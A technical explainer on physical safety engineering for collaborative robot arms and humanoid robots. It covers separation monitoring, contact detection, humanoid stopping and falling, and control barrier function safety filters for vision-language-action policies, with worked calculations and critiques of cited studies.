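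In the simplest version, the system always assumed a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and kept a zone with a radius of 1.75 metres around each part of the arm. The task took 90 seconds on average, and the robot stood still for 65 percent of that time. In the best version, the system continually calculated how fast the arm could stop from its current posture and speed, and counted only motion towards the person. The stopping time fell to 0.17 seconds and the radius to 0.46 metres, and the task took 36 seconds. The average number of stops fell from 20 to 7.

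The smaller zone depends on an accurate model of the arm and on a camera that sees the person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that some methods let a robot keep moving with someone about 20 centimetres away, provided they have continuous measurements of the person's position. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in 125 milliseconds, so the system has to detect the person, do the calculation and brake the arm within that time.

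A robot can also slow to a speed at which contact would be tolerable, without stopping. Bricher and Müller tested this with an arm that tightened screws on an engine block while one person worked nearby. With their best network for recognising people, the arm finished over 15 percent sooner than with a conventional laser scanner, which can't tell a person from an object. But their networks sometimes failed to recognise a person in certain poses, and beyond five metres from the camera some position errors exceeded half a metre.

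### Detecting contact

A robot that touches a person, whether by design or by mistake, can stop when it detects the contact. One detection method uses the torque in the joints. The controller calculates the torque that the current motion should require, given the arm's mass, friction and gravity, and subtracts it from the measured torque. The difference is the external torque, which should be close to zero unless something is pushing on the arm. If it exceeds a threshold, the arm stops.

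The threshold is a torque, so the force needed to trigger it depends on where the contact occurs. If the threshold is 10 newton-metres, a push of 20 newtons triggers it at half a metre from the joint's axis. At ten centimetres, it takes 100 newtons, unless the push reaches another joint's threshold first.

The same calculation shows how a load can cause a false alarm. A 1.5 kg kettle held 80 centimetres from the shoulder adds 12 newton-metres of torque. If the controller's model doesn't include the kettle, the controller may treat the extra torque as a collision and stop the arm. Raising the threshold to 20 newton-metres, the value Bricher and Müller used, prevents this false alarm but doubles the force a person can feel before the arm responds.

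A sensitive skin measures contact directly. In *Stretchable, Flexible, Scalable Smart Skin Sensors for Robotic Position and Force Estimation*, O'Neill, Lu and colleagues (2018) attached a thin sheet of silicone, carbon nanotubes and conductive fabric to a robot arm and wired it to the emergency-stop circuit. The electronics read the skin 150 times a second and triggered a stop when the force reached half a newton, about the weight of a tennis ball. The skin detected every touch in 20 trials with a silicone finger and 20 with a person's arm.

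The robot took about 100 milliseconds to stop even at 3 millimetres per second, and it advanced less than a third of a millimetre in that time. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that braked evenly over the same 100 milliseconds would travel another 5 centimetres before stopping. The 40 successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a skin that missed 7 percent of touches would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 40 trials.

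### Padding, sensor and stop compared

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* measures separately how a skin's padding and its sensor affect collision forces. The researchers came from the Czech Technical University in Prague and from Blue Danube Robotics, the company that makes the skin. Each pad is an airtight cushion with pressure sensors inside. A touch raises the pressure, and a rise of 100 pascals triggers a stop. Slow changes caused by weather or temperature do not. The air inside is slightly above atmospheric pressure, so a puncture lowers the pressure, which also stops the robot. A set costs 9,000 to 16,000 euros.

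The team drove three robots into a measuring device more than 2,000 times. A spring and a rubber layer gave the device roughly the stiffness of the back of a hand. The team fixed the device in place to simulate a trapped hand and mounted it on a 5.3 kg sliding carriage to simulate a free one. They compared a bare arm, an arm with padding but no stop signal from the skin, and an arm with a working skin. The two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, moved at 0.2 to 0.5 m/s in the trapped tests and at up to 0.7 m/s in the other tests, with three repetitions of each collision.

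The table shows how the average peak force on the UR10e changed compared with a bare arm on its least restrictive safety settings.

| Setup | Trapped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Padding only | −6% | −40% |
| Working skin, category 2 stop | −10% | −39% |
| Working skin, category 2 stop, stricter arm settings | −32% | not tested |
| Working skin, category 1 emergency stop | −56% | not tested |

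For a free hand, the sensor added nothing to the benefit of the padding. In the spring model, the force on the carriage peaks about 11 milliseconds after contact with a bare arm, which leaves the motors hardly any time to brake. For a trapped hand, the peak comes after about 22 milliseconds, and the same sensor and padding reduced the force by 10 percent with a gentle stop and by 56 percent with a harder one.

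Padding alone did little to protect a trapped hand. It absorbs some of the impact, but it also makes the arm's own sensors detect the contact later.

After a gentle stop, the UR10e bounced back from the device. The emergency stop, which was harder, locked the arm's joints, and it kept pressing on the device, although with less than the 140 newtons permitted for sustained contact. The KUKA arms also stayed where they had hit. One of them was a 255 kg industrial robot that the team didn't dare drive into the fixed device without a working skin.

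Stopping still mattered a great deal. When the team switched off both the skin's stop and the torque-based stop on the KUKA iiwa, the force on the fixed measuring device exceeded 500 newtons, the top of its range, even at low speeds. The measurements cover only a blunt pad hitting an artificial hand along a straight line, so they are of little use for predicting the force when a robot hits a face, carries a screwdriver or moves faster.

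### Unnecessary stops and bypassed sensors

A light curtain stops the arm whether a person or a cardboard box breaks the beam. It can't detect that a robot inside its own work area is putting the wrong chemical into a bottle that someone will open later. Contact sensors have a similar weakness. A care robot has to press on a patient to help them sit up, and the force may be the same whether it is supporting an arm or bending it the wrong way.

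Presence sensors are hardest to use when a robot's task requires it to come close to someone. A robot that hands over a cup has to enter the zone in which speed and separation monitoring would stop it. The designer can shrink the zone or switch it off for that task, but safety then depends on low speed and contact detection.

Frequent stops also give people a reason to disable a sensor. In the simplest version that Scalera and colleagues tested, the arm stopped about every four and a half seconds while someone was walking past. It restarted by itself, but if each stop had required a walk to a reset button, operators would soon have looked for a way to bypass the sensor. The failure rates in the Siemens example don't include deliberate tampering, such as taping a magnet to a gate switch.

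Under the 2025 edition of ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on gates and guards, designers should expect people to try to bypass interlocks and should make this harder, according to IBF Solutions. The standard now also covers trapped-key systems as a separate type. In a typical system, the key that opens the gate stays locked in the machine's control panel until someone switches the machine off, and the machine can't restart until the key is returned. A person can take the key inside with them so that nobody else can start the arm while they are next to it.

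## Robots that fall when their power is cut

Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it becomes safe when it loses power, as an arm bolted to the floor does once its brakes hold the joints. A two-legged robot isn't fail-passive, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. Its safe state, the condition it must reach after a fault, is to stand still under the control of a working computer.

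Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. They reproduce failure rates for a Siemens emergency stop that ends with two contactors, which cut the power. On a humanoid, a balancing controller takes the contactors' place, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. Without that rate, nobody can establish one for the whole stop, however reliable the light curtain and the safety controller are.

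### What a fall can do

A robot about the size of the Unitree G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use, weighs 35 kg and stands 1.3 metres tall. If its centre of mass is 70 cm above the floor, a fall releases up to 240 joules. By comparison, a 5 kg arm moving at 1 m/s carries 2.5 joules. The humanoid has the energy for this fall even when it is standing still, so a speed limit doesn't reduce it.

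If the joints lock, the robot topples roughly like a rod. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, its head reaches someone standing 65 centimetres away after about three quarters of a second and hits them at 2.2 m/s. The end of such a rod has an effective mass of 12 kg on impact. For that mass, the speed limit under the ISO contact model would be 0.6 m/s against a chest.

If the joints go limp instead, the robot crumples. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a G1 falling after a hard push or a leg joint failure, and compared four ways of controlling it on the way down. Switching off all joint torque, which is what a power cut does, gave the worst results for contact force, kinetic energy and how hard the joints hit their end stops. An ordinary walking controller also did badly, causing higher contact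 forces than holding the robot's default pose, presumably because nobody had trained it for falling.

The contact forces and joint impacts measure damage to the robot. Of the three, kinetic energy comes closest to measuring the danger to a person standing next to the robot.

### Stopping in the middle of a step

A walking robot may have one foot in the air when the order to stop arrives. With both feet on the floor it can slow down quickly, but on one foot it generally has to finish the step before stopping, as Ding and colleagues explain.

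It has to put that foot near what roboticists call the capture point, the place where it could step and come to rest. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum of height h moving at speed v, the capture point lies

v√(h/g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 70 centimetres, the square root is 0.27 seconds, so at 1 m/s the capture point is 27 centimetres ahead. If the robot's toes are only 10 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, it can stop without another step from at most 0.37 m/s.

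The capture point also moves while the foot is in the air. In this model, its distance from the point of support doubles about every 0.19 seconds. A robot that receives the order just after lifting a foot therefore needs more time and a longer step to stop than one whose foot is about to land. Anyone calculating the safety distance has to assume that the order arrives at the worst moment in the stride.

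Braking harder doesn't solve this, because a robot that brakes too hard tips forward over its toes. In the same model, it can decelerate at no more than gb/h, where b is the distance from the centre of mass to the toes. If b is 10 centimetres, the limit is 1.4 m/s², a seventh of what the arm in the earlier examples could manage. Even locking an arm can upset the robot's balance. If a 35 kg robot suddenly locks a 5 kg arm that was swinging forward at 2 m/s, its whole body drifts forward at about 0.3 m/s, which uses up three quarters of the 10-centimetre margin.

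The robot then has to keep balancing for as long as it stands. A humanoid that has stopped perfectly can still fall ten minutes later if a sensor drops out or somebody bumps into it.

### A stop chain for a Unitree G1

Ding and colleagues built a safety system around a G1 to test the limits of existing methods. The robot picked up a one-inch cube at one workstation, walked along a conveyor and dropped it at a second workstation. Its workspace measured about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

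When a person or the robot itself breaks a beam, or someone presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop message over a wireless link. A program on the robot's Linux computer receives the message and commands Unitree's walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot stays still until an operator resets it. The motors keep their power throughout, so the stop loosely resembles category 1, although the team hasn't verified whether or when the power eventually goes off.

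The table gives the time each stage takes. Some figures come from data sheets or settings and others from measurements.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Setting |
| Safety controller completes a program cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless link delivers the message | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms | Measured; the upper bound is a setting |
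| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured on video |

The 192 milliseconds is the length of a watchdog timer, which stops the robot automatically if valid messages fail to arrive. A shorter timer would detect a broken link sooner, but brief bursts of interference would also stop the robot more often. The team could keep the timer fairly short because the robot never left the range of a single wireless access point. In a large warehouse, a robot has to switch between access points as it walks, which adds delay.

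The stages add up to 0.37 seconds in the best case and about 1.1 seconds in the worst, or 1.27 if the message takes as long as the watchdog allows. The robot's own stop accounts for one second of the worst-case total, so an instantaneous safety controller and radio link would hardly help.

Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 metres in 1.12 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.27 seconds. Adding the 128 millimetres for reaching through the curtain, from the earlier ISO 13855 example, gives a separation of 1.9 or 2.2 metres.

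Both distances are longer than the short side of the cell. If the curtain stood across one of the short ends, the robot would have to stay within about a metre of the opposite end. Engineers could move the curtain outwards instead, but if the open side is the long one, the empty strip between the cell and the curtain would take up more floor than the cell.

The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 m/s, it would travel 14 centimetres before it began to slow and another 25 while stopping, if it slowed evenly over one second. Ding and colleagues limit this by restricting the robot's speed and the places it walks to.

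### Twelve lost connections

The team tested one kind of fault on the moving robot, the loss of its connection to the safety controller. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the cable leading to it and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the G1 came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an older version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, whose safety controller was outside the robot. Digit fell over if communication with it failed, so the safety system created a new hazard. The company later put a safety controller on board. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, an emergency stop now leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling.

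Twelve successes are still compatible with a robot that falls in as many as one in five such stops.

All four methods also left the robot's own computer running. That computer isn't safety-rated, and it runs both the balancing controller and the program that receives the stop message. A crash could disable both the stop and the robot's balance, and neither the light curtain nor the safety controller could do anything about it.

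Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, including people breaking the light curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or drops it. They have left the reliability results to a follow-up study, along with stopping distances at different speeds, the number of needless stops and how much packet loss the watchdog tolerates. They do not claim that the complete system meets a certified safety level.

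### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid can stop safely from some positions but not others, so it would help to know at each moment whether a stop would succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate this for a G1 in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*.

The network takes the robot's current state x and estimates the probability V(x) that a particular stopping controller would bring the robot to a stable standing posture within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint going past its limit. If the estimate is too low, the monitor can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state from which it could no longer stop safely. This probability depends on the stopping controller as well as the robot, so a better controller makes more states safe.

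For training examples, the researchers recorded the G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They loaded individual moments from these recordings into a simulator, triggered the stop and noted whether it succeeded. Most moments during walking were easy cases, so they sampled more densely where the network had been making mistakes. This required about 40 percent fewer examples than uniform sampling and gave nearly the same accuracy.

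Most of the failures were collisions rather than falls. The stopping controller moves the arms to a default posture without accounting for what is around the robot, so a G1 that stopped while reaching into the cart would typically keep its feet planted but hit something with its upper body. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A person handing something to a humanoid would be within its reach at a similar moment.

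The monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how cautious the designers make it. In simulation, at a balanced setting, it detected 94 percent of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 6 percent of safe ones. At the strictest setting, it detected 99.4 percent of unsafe states but wrongly flagged 38 percent of safe ones.

On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94 percent of unsafe states but also flagged 30 percent of safe ones. About a third of all moments in this task were unsafe, so it would have given a warning roughly half the time. A robot that acted on every warning would probably never have emptied the cart. The test's safe and unsafe labels also came from simulated stops rather than real ones, and the researchers have not yet connected the monitor to the system that switches controllers.

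The monitor's main weakness was high-friction floors. When the simulated friction went above the range used in training, its accuracy on unsafe states dropped from 89 to 75 percent. The robot's feet stuck where they would otherwise have slipped a little, and it tipped over them. Putting a rubber mat on a kitchen floor could therefore reduce the monitor's accuracy.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second safety integrity level in industrial standards. That seems wrong for a monitor in constant use. SIL 2 does permit one failure in a hundred uses, but only for a function used about once a year or less, such as closing a chemical reactor's emergency shutoff valve. For a function in frequent use, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours.

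If a robot passed through 60 risky moments an hour and the monitor missed 0.6 percent of them, the monitor would miss one about every three hours. Most misses would be harmless because the robot would not need to stop at that moment, but the miss rate would still be hundreds of thousands of times the limit. The 0.6 percent figure holds only for one task, one simulator and the kinds of floor that simulator covers.

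Ding and two Siemens colleagues worked on both studies, and their later paper more cautiously describes the monitor's output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee. A certifier would want to know how often the monitor and the stopping controller fail together, including in situations nobody simulated. Meanwhile, the monitor can reduce the number of bad stops, and engineers can use its list of unsafe moments to see what to fix in the stopping controller.

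### Kneeling or sitting down

A humanoid can also make itself temporarily fail-passive by kneeling or sitting in a stable position on the floor, where it can lose power without falling.

Agility's Digit 5, announced in September 2026, does something like this. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it drops to its knees in a promotional video when someone comes round a corner. An Agility interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes the general approach as recognising a person and then powering off parts of the robot.

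The robot has to start sitting down early, though. If it takes a tenth of a second to detect someone and two seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.4 metres before it finishes. Someone who comes round a corner two metres away would reach the robot while it was still moving, and it needs a working balance controller until it is fully down. Sensors elsewhere in the building could provide an earlier warning. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors.

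The other weak point is that Digit 5 relies on AI algorithms to recognise people. If the algorithms miss someone, nothing triggers the robot to sit down. A fence protects people without having to detect them. Agility kept every earlier Digit in the field behind barriers for this kind of reason, even after adding the onboard safety controller.

But fences take up a lot of room. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), an Agility executive points out that a warehouse can't put a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. Kneeling saves that space but interrupts the work whenever someone walks past, and a robot in a busy aisle might spend much of its shift kneeling. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so its customers don't yet know how often this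 will happen.

### Wheels, softer falls and lighter robots

A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright without power as long as its centre of mass remains over the area between its wheels. A robot that balances on two wheels falls when its power is cut, as a humanoid does. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar robots on wheels and a bigger safety risk near people.

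A wheeled robot can still tip if it brakes too hard. The limit is again gb/h, where b is now the distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the wheelbase. If b is 25 centimetres and the centre of mass is 80 centimetres high, the robot can brake at up to 3.1 m/s² and needs at least 16 centimetres to stop from 1 m/s. A wider base lets the robot brake harder but makes a narrow kitchen more difficult to get through. Wheels also restrict where the robot can go. The investment researcher Sacra says Digit can walk over obstacles that would stop wheeled robots, including ramps, kerbs and dock plates.

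A legged robot that can't avoid falling can still fall in a way that does less damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise when a G1 can no longer avoid a fall and a second to control how it lands. The robot rolls, spreads the impact over sturdy parts and keeps its head and hands clear. This cut the peak contact force by 68 percent compared with an unprotected fall. Shi and colleagues' policy learned instead to brace the robot with bent arms that form a triangle with the ground, and to spread the legs to lower the body.

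Neither method accounts for people nearby. The first network in *SafeFall* receives joint readings and the motion of the robot's body but no camera images, and training penalised impacts to the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts to the torso. A robot that has learned to land on its torso may therefore land on a toddler. The network learned to recognise a fall from the last 100 milliseconds before impact. A supervisor couldn't press a button in that time, and a bystander would have trouble stepping aside.

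Halving a robot's mass or the height of its centre of mass halves the energy of a fall, whatever causes it. But a light robot can't carry much, because a heavy object held out in front pulls it off balance. The G1 in the Siemens cell carried a one-inch cube. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and that load alone would release about 220 joules if dropped from a metre, nearly as much as a whole G1 falling over.

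## Bounded action policies and filters that correct each command

Stopping a humanoid mid-task can make it fall over or hit something with its arms. A program between the policy and the motors can often avoid a stop by replacing a dangerous command with a safer one. The simplest such program keeps every command within a fixed range. In each control period, a safety filter also uses the positions of the robot and nearby hazards to work out which commands are safe.

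### Fixed bounds

A bounded action policy can only issue commands within a fixed range, whatever its neural network outputs. Engineers usually bound position, speed, acceleration and torque. If a policy sends an arm a new target position 100 times a second, a speed limit of 0.25 m/s keeps each target within 2.5 millimetres of the last. An acceleration limit of 10 m/s² limits the change in speed to 0.1 m/s per command.

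The program that receives the policy's output can enforce these bounds by comparing each number with its limit. The comparison takes almost no time, but an attacker who takes over the policy's computer can disable it. A motor drive can enforce a torque bound by limiting the current, and it keeps doing so even if that computer crashes. A weak motor or a mechanical end stop is harder still to override, because software changes don't affect it.

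A bound applies to every command, so it works without detecting an attack. If an adversarial patch on the table makes the policy command 3 m/s and the bound is 0.25 m/s, the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, just as it would if a bug had caused the command. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that a check on the final action can still work after the defences for the prompt, the images and the plan have all failed.

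Bounds can change the direction of a movement as well as its speed. Suppose a policy commands 2 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s upwards, and the limit in each direction is 1 m/s. Cutting only the forward speed to 1 m/s makes the arm climb at 27 degrees instead of 14. Halving both speeds keeps the original direction.

*ActSafeGuard* (2026) does this kind of scaling inside the policy. Many VLAs produce an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps, and the method shortens any step that would cross a bound. The policy also trains with the bounds, so it can learn to work within them. People still have to choose the bounds, from knowledge of the task or from the range of movements in the demonstrations. Bounds taken from demonstrations may allow movements that are too fast near somebody's face.

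### Permitted commands that add up to harm

Suppose a gripper is resting on someone's hand on a table, and the policy keeps commanding it downwards at the permitted 0.25 m/s. Each new target is 2.5 millimetres lower than the last. The arm can't follow, so its motors push harder as the target gets further away. If the controller has a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, each command adds 5 newtons, and the force reaches the sustained limit of 140 newtons after 28 commands, or 0.28 seconds. Every command stays within the speed limit, and only a bound on torque would have kept the force down.

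Similarly, an arm can be within both its position and speed bounds and still be unable to stop in time. An arm moving at 1 m/s with a maximum braking rate of 10 m/s² needs 5 centimetres to stop. If it is one centimetre from a plane it must not cross, it will overshoot the plane by at least 4 centimetres, whatever the next command is.

An action can pass the immediate safety check and still leave the policy no chance of finishing the task safely. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call this a "safe dead end" in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. For example, a robot carrying a hot pan might move slowly and correctly into a corner, then have to pass a child to reach the only free surface. Another controller might still find a safe way out, but the robot's own policy cannot.

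Their method waits for an alarm, such as one for stalled progress, and then compares a few alternative actions by how well the task could still end after each. In one simulated episode, a robot looking for an apple kept retrying forward moves that failed, and accumulated a safety cost of 23 without reaching it. A method that looked only at the next move ended the episode early without reaching the apple, with a safety cost of 3. The new method reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. Across six simulated settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 percent and kept task success within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. If the alarm doesn't go off, the robot executes the original policy's action even when it leads to a dead end.

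### How a safety filter chooses a command

A fixed speed limit low enough to protect a face slows the robot down even when the nearest person is in another room. A safety filter can let the robot move fast when it is far from hazards and slow it as it approaches one.

The designer describes safety with a function h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. In the simplest case, h is the signed distance from the gripper to a boundary drawn around a hazard, positive outside the boundary, zero on it and negative inside.

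The filter then requires every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. This is the control barrier condition, and a function h for which some available command can always satisfy it is a control barrier function. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

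Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's. It finds the command u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the policy's command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. For most robot models, the safety condition is linear in the command u, so finding the correction is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond.

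If α is 10 per second and the filter can set the robot's speed directly, the condition limits the speed towards the hazard to ten times the distance, which is 3 m/s at 30 centimetres and 0.5 m/s at 5 centimetres. If the policy commands 1 m/s towards a hazard 5 centimetres away and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter halves the speed towards the hazard and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm slides past the hazard instead of stopping in front of it.

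However, this version ignores the limit on how hard the arm can brake. To keep its speed at ten times the remaining distance, an arm moving at 3 m/s would have to decelerate at 30 m/s², three times what the arm in the earlier examples can manage. The safe set must therefore account for the arm's speed as well as its position.

### An arm that keeps trying to go faster

The stopping-distance formula provides a suitable function. For an arm at distance d from the boundary, moving towards it at speed v,

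h = d − vτ − v²/(2a).

The quantity h is the distance that would be left if the arm stopped now. With a delay τ of 10 milliseconds and a deceleration a of 10 m/s², an arm 30 centimetres away may move at up to √(0.01 + 6) − 0.1, or about 2.35 m/s, the speed at which h is zero.

Suppose the arm is moving at 2.35 m/s when it is 30 centimetres away, and the policy commands 3 m/s in every period from then on. The filter recalculates the highest permitted speed every 10 milliseconds.

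| Time | Distance left | Policy's command | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 30.0 cm | 3 m/s | 2.35 m/s |
| 10 ms | 27.6 cm | 3 m/s | 2.25 m/s |
| 20 ms | 25.4 cm | 3 m/s | 2.16 m/s |
| 30 ms | 23.2 cm | 3 m/s | 2.06 m/s |
| 100 ms | 10.9 cm | 3 m/s | 1.38 m/s |
| 200 ms | 1.4 cm | 3 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 250 ms | 0.1 cm | 3 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

In each of the first periods, the filter lowers the speed by just under 0.1 m/s, about as much as the brakes can deliver in 10 milliseconds. The policy commands full speed throughout, but the arm almost comes to rest just short of the boundary after a quarter of a second, when a person with a stop button would hardly have begun to move their hand.

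The constant α makes no difference in this example because the arm is already at its limit. When an arm approaches the limit from farther away, a small α makes it slow down early, and a large α lets it keep its speed and brake hard at the end.

Running the filter faster helps a little. At 20 Hz the delay is 50 milliseconds and the permitted speed at 30 centimetres is 2.0 m/s. At 1 kHz it is 2.44 m/s, only 0.09 m/s more than at 100 Hz.

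A digital filter acts in discrete steps, so it uses a one-step version of the condition. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) writes it as h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), where γ is the share of the remaining margin that the robot may use in one step. The usual filter looks only one step ahead. A VLA has already computed a whole chunk of actions, so this method applies the condition to all of them and can bend the path early instead of braking at the last moment. But its corrections to the later actions depend on a prediction of where everything will be by then.

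### Filters tested on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter it describes as the first to add control barrier functions to a VLA. At the start of a task, a vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at an image and names the object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and the filter uses depth measurements to model it as an ellipsoid. The filter models the gripper as a second ellipsoid, and h measures how far apart the two are. It then corrects π0.5's commands 20 times a second. Each correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 2% of the time the policy needs.

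The team tested it on 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 83 to 31 percent. Task success rose from 58 to 68 percent, because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked its view or path. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54 to 46 percent.

AEGIS protects only the gripper and doesn't track moving obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends it with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and updates the hazard's position every five control steps by tracking small patches of the camera image. On a laptop processor, the barrier calculation takes at most 2.2 milliseconds 99 percent of the time. In simulations with still and slowly moving hazards, the share of episodes with a collision fell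 from 66 to 27 percent.

These collision rates include very light touches, because the benchmark counts a collision whenever the hazard moves by more than a millimetre. The share of episodes in which the robot itself touched the hazard fell from 54 to 13 percent. In a test with a small physical arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched it in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without. It completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without.

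*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, ATACOM, which reshapes the range of available commands so that any command from the policy becomes a movement that respects the limits. For example, a command to move into the table becomes a movement along its surface. The policy runs at 15 Hz and the filter at 60 Hz, so the filter can correct each action about four times as the arm moves. At 1 m/s, the arm travels 1.7 centimetres between corrections, compared with 6.7 centimetres between the policy's actions.

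They tested this with π0 on a real Franka arm, which had to put fruit and balls in a box without hitting the table or the obstacles around it. They report that the filtered arm always stayed within its limits, while the unfiltered one often hit the table or knocked things over. Successful runs took an average of 25 seconds with the filter and 23 without it. On the easiest task, the filtered arm succeeded more often because keeping it off the table also improved its grasp.

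| Filter | Rate | Collisions, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues), simulated Franka arm | 20 Hz | 83% and 31% of episodes | 58% and 68% |
| Five ellipsoids (Agarwal), simulated Franka arm | 20 Hz | 66% and 27% of episodes | 63% and 61% |
| Five ellipsoids (Agarwal), SO-101 arm | 20 Hz | 11 and 3 of 16 episodes | 13 and 11 of 16 |
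| ATACOM (Tölle and colleagues), Franka arm | 60 Hz | Frequent and none | Similar on average |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves. Their filter therefore had much better information than a filter that has to find obstacles on its own.

Filters can also keep a robot from completing its task, which average success rates don't show. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.5 percent of episodes without a filter and 22 percent with the five-ellipsoid filter. Hu and colleagues saw robots steer round an obstacle and then behave erratically, because the detour had taken them higher than they had usually been in training. A policy that outputs actions in chunks also can't respond to a correction until its next observation, so it may keep pushing towards the same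 obstacle for the rest of the chunk.

Developers can use the filter's corrections to improve the policy. The method in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) records the corrections a barrier filter would have made, without applying them, and trains the policy on those records. The robot then runs without the filter. This removes the conflict between the filter and the policy, but it also removes the hard limit, so safety depends on the neural network again.

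### What the guarantee depends on

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. Still, 31 percent of their episodes contained a collision. They attribute most of these collisions to perception failures, such as choosing the wrong object or cutting away part of its shape.

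In the worked example, if the boundary is 5 centimetres closer than the filter calculates, the arm is still moving at 0.9 m/s when it gets there, which is above the 0.84 m/s the contact model allows for a 5 kg arm against a chest. Agarwal's system misplaced moving hazards by about 5 centimetres. Not all of that error lies in the direction of approach, but a margin of a centimetre or two would still be too small.

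The example also assumes that the boundary stays still. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the permitted speed at 30 centimetres drops from 2.35 to about 1.2 m/s. A filter that treats the person as stationary will allow the higher speed, and the person will cover 39 centimetres before the arm stops. Agarwal's filter updates the hazard's position but has no term for its velocity. The simulated hazards moved at only 5 centimetres a second, so the tests show little about how the filter would perform when someone reaches across a table.

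The filter also needs an accurate model of the robot. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while its gripper stays still, so a filter that covers only the gripper may allow the elbow to hit someone. Agarwal's filter uses the gripper command to predict how the wrist and forearm will move, but the arm's own controller may reach the same gripper position by moving the joints differently. Agarwal's filter also has no ellipsoids for the elbow or upper arm.

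A filter can command a deceleration, but the motors may not deliver it. With a heavy load, or an arm moving downwards, the actual deceleration might be 5 m/s² instead of 10. An arm allowed to reach 2.35 m/s at 30 centimetres from the boundary would then cross it at about 1.6 m/s, even if it braked as hard as possible throughout.

Sometimes no safe command exists. If a child's hand appears 20 centimetres in front of an arm that needs 30 centimetres to stop, h is negative from the start, and the optimisation may have no solution. Designers handle this case very differently. Agarwal's program logs the problem and executes the policy's original command, while the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) triggers an emergency stop. For a fixed arm, the stop is better because braking at least reduces the speed of impact. A humanoid needs a more careful response, such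 as switching to a backup controller that can keep it on its feet.

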